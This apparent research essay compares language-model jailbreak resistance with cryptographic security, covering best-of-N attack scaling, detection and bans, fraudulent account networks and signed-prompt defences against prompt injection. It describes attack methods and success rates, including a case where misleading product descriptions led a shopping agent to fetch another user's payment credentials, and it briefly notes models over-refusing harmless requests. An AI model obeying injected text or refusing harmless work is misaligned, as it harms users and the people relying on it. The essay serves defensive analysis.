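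The best attack depends on which resource is scarce. When He and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a method that searches through rewritten prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for the best-of-N attack. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded more often, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. Another method, ReNeLLM, averaged only 3.9 calls per request across five targets, but relied on many calls to the attacker's own model. This suits an attacker who has spare hardware and wants to keep their account. A provider can therefore make attacks more difficult without extra computation, by detecting them sooner or making new accounts harder to open.

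Such measures can inconvenience ordinary users, as can a model that refuses too much. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models owed some of their unusual robustness to excessive caution, which sometimes made them reject harmless requests. Counting operations does not measure this inconvenience. A short refusal takes less computation than a full answer, so a model that wrongly refuses requests would even appear to need less computation to defend.

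## How does a power law compare with cryptographic security?

An attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ random guesses at a 128-bit key (more than 100 million for every person alive) finds it with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, or about three in 10²¹. In 2024, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 78% of harmful requests using 10,000 attempts per request.

### What extra protection costs each side

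Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the defender, and adding twenty bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a million. Adversarial training is much less efficient for the defender. If the trend that Howe and colleagues measured continued, the defender would need more than a million times as much training to multiply the attacker's work by a million.

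If a developer divides every request's chance of success per attempt by ten, an attacker can get almost the same results by making ten times as many attempts, because (1 − p/10)^(10N) is close to (1 − p)^N when p is small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If every attack became 18 times less likely to work, attackers would need 18 times as many attempts, which is about the increase that four extra key bits would add to a brute-force search.

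A defender can make a cryptographic key as long as necessary, and the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially with its length. Nobody has found a comparable setting for language models. When human testers attacked o1-preview, raising its reasoning from the lowest level to the highest only doubled the number of attempts per success, the same gain as adding one bit to a key.

The two fields also respond differently when someone finds an attack. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 GPU-years. That is roughly comparable to the 30 GPU-years it took to factor the 270-digit RSA number, though the chips may differ. The search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them and keeps testing those protections against new and adapted attacks. The owner of an RSA key can instead switch to a longer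 one, which slows down every known attack.

Testing alone can't establish cryptographic security. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about 0.03%. Showing by experiment that it is below 2⁻¹²⁸ would take more attempts than trying every key. Statistical guarantees have a similar limit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a guardrail, a model that allows or blocks inputs, but notes that the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who sends many queries and needs only one to pass.

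### The power law slows the attacker too

In the earlier Beta example, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is about 1.69 · N^(−0.4). Solving for N gives the attacker's cost:

| Requests still unbroken | Attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,200 |
| 1% | about 370,000 |
| 0.1% | about 117 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the attacker's failure rate takes about 316 times as many attempts (10^(1/0.4)). If every request had the example's average success chance of 9.1% per attempt, the attacker would need only about 24 more attempts for each tenfold reduction.

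However, the power law protects only the hardest requests. In the same example, about 30% of requests have more than a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and an attacker who would accept any of them can start there. Random keys are all equally hard to guess, so an attacker gains nothing by looking for an easy one.

Developers can try to make models hardest to jailbreak for the most dangerous requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a subset of misuse.

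### What the curve leaves out

Most experiments could not check the lower rows of the table. In a test set of 159 requests, 1% is fewer than two requests. Feng and colleagues also warn that their forecasts may not apply to other requests.

Best-of-N is also only one attack, so its curve gives a lower bound on the risk from the best attacker. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prompt full of examples of a model complying, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A curve based only on the fixed templates that AI4I tested would have made both models look almost perfectly safe, even though rewritten prompts succeeded. But a cryptographic theorem covers every attacker within its computing limit, including those using methods nobody has thought of.

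Counting attempts per request can also overstate an attacker's work, because a universal jailbreak works on many requests, whereas finding one random key doesn't help find the next. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that took about 660,000 queries to develop in one case. Attacks of this type transfer readily to other requests, so if one worked on 10,000 requests, its development would average 66 queries per request. Skilled people can sometimes find a universal jailbreak quickly. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

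An attacker must also recognise success. Someone who guesses an encryption key knows it is right when the file becomes readable, but someone with 10,000 replies to a technical question may not know which are correct. Suppose a check passes every correct reply and 5% of the wrong ones. If 1% of replies are correct, then 17% of those that pass are correct. If only 0.1% are correct, the share falls to 2%. Making ten times as many attempts doesn't raise this share, because the number of wrong replies that pass also grows.

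Anthropic takes this into account in its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A technique gets a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to sort its good outputs from its bad ones. Sorting is easier when the attacker can test the outputs directly, for example by running a program.

### Stopping the attacker before they succeed

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, which a computer could try in an instant. It still protects a bank card because the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, so a thief has only a 0.03% chance of guessing the PIN. Limiting attempts can protect a language model in the same way, but only if each attempt is unlikely to work. In the Beta example, an attacker limited to ten attempts per request still succeeds on 41% of requests.

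Safeguards are less effective when the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Detection can end the attack early. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker banned, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that success comes before the ban is

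0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%.

Without detection, this attacker would eventually succeed, but with detection the attacker makes only about nine attempts on average before succeeding or being banned. If the developer then cuts the success chance to 0.1% per attempt, the attacker's overall chance falls to about 1%. Planning more attempts no longer makes up for the lower success chance, because the attacker is usually banned first.

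Detection works even better if the attacker needs several separate successes. The chance of three successes before a ban is (1/11)³, or less than one in a thousand. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological and chemical misuse. It is less concerned about a single reply getting past one layer of defence because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In the ban example, the attacker's chance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as in cryptography, but only if every step carries the same risk. A universal jailbreak that works on the first step may make the others easy.

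A provider can also respond without banning an account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed than the first. The usual calculation of success over N attempts assumes that each attempt is equally likely to succeed.

Repeated use also exposes honest users to false alarms. If one harmless request in 10,000 is wrongly flagged, about 10% of people who send 1,000 requests will be flagged at least once. Providers therefore need more evidence than a single flag. OpenAI may send accounts that reach a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer.

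According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. The totals cover many kinds of violation, so they don't show how often Anthropic catches people attempting jailbreaks.

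### New accounts and parallel attempts

The 9% figure holds only if a ban ends the attack. An attacker who can open a new account starts again with the same chance and needs 11 accounts on average to succeed. If the developer cuts the success chance per attempt tenfold, the average rises to 101. The defender's gain is again proportional, although a new account usually costs more than another attempt.

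Bans also take time. If an attacker can make 1,000 attempts before the provider reacts, and each independently has a 1% chance of working, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

Some organisations can obtain many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. These companies wanted ordinary replies, not jailbreaks, but a similar network could spread jailbreak attempts across its accounts. Even if each account had only a 0.01% chance of success before its ban, 20,000 independent accounts would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

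This calculation no longer holds if the provider can link the accounts and ban them together. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data about their requests. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI may extend a ban to a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that switching between accounts takes money and effort, and can itself create suspicious patterns.

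Monitoring many requests together could also catch automated searches. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that its attack triggers so many flags that a range of real systems would ban the user. The published figures don't include the chance that a single jailbreak attempt leads to a ban, so the 10% in the example is an assumption.

### Signing trusted instructions

To get a cryptographic gap, a defender has to make the attack require something like forging a signature. Defenses against prompt injection are a natural place for such a requirement, because an agent shouldn't follow orders contained in the web pages or documents it reads.

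*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt. When an agent turns a user's prompt into smaller tasks, each new prompt includes a record of the original and can add restrictions but not remove them. *A2AS* (2025) instead attaches an integrity hash, a short fingerprint computed from a prompt's content, origin and other data, so that software can reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match. If the signing key stays secret, an attacker who hides an instruction in a document has a negligible chance of forging a valid signature for it, however many variants they try.

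However, the agent has to read the document to do its job, and the model may follow an unsigned instruction anyway. Willison (2026) discusses research on "role confusion", in which a change that people barely notice alters who a model treats as the author of a text. An attacker with almost no chance of forging the signature may therefore still have a measurable chance of influencing the model without one.

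Software outside the model can enforce the separation more reliably. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a system with two models. One plans the work and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planning model can refer to the other model's output by a label without reading it, so injected text can't affect which tools are used. Injected text can still affect the content those tools handle. For example, if the task is to email John a summary of the day's appointments, a malicious calendar entry can alter the summary.

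In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) showed how an attack can succeed without breaking any signature. They studied the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets software agents shop for people and requires signatures on the user's intent, the cart and the payment. According to the protocol's security document, preventing prompt injection is infeasible and the goal is to limit the damage.

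Louck and colleagues put misleading text in product descriptions. When the agent ran on the Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the text made it fetch another user's payment credentials in 90% of trials and, in 56%, fill the cart with items that didn't match what the user saw. In a third attack, a single factual claim about stock or a product's lineage made the agent choose a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials. The signatures were valid, and the cart matched the shop's listing.

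The defence ties each credential lookup to the session that requested it and each item in the cart to the listing. It blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms. The third attack leaves no mismatch to detect, so the defence requires the user to confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise.

In the signature construction of Garg and colleagues, a computationally bounded attacker can't change the classifier's answer without altering something the signature protects. A shopping agent, however, has to consider descriptions that merchants are entitled to write, and no signature can show that the agent weighed them sensibly.

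### When the user is the attacker

Signed instructions don't stop an authorised user from making a harmful request, because the signature is genuine. Cryptography can still help establish who is asking. For high-risk cybersecurity work such as developing exploits, Anthropic considers that legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

OpenAI already gives some verified users more freedom. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under ordinary access and 92% under a trusted-access setting called Daybreak Blue.

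A provider can make such a credential as hard to forge as any signature, but an attacker can steal one instead, or an authorised user can misuse their own. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model, and individual members must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue.

Attackers can also ignore the credential and try to jailbreak the public model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model with different safeguards. It also says that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Anthropic instead aims to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or require a lot of resources, and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

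A credential would provide a cryptographic barrier to a dangerous capability only if the public model lacked that capability altogether. Security researchers without the credential would then lose the capability too.
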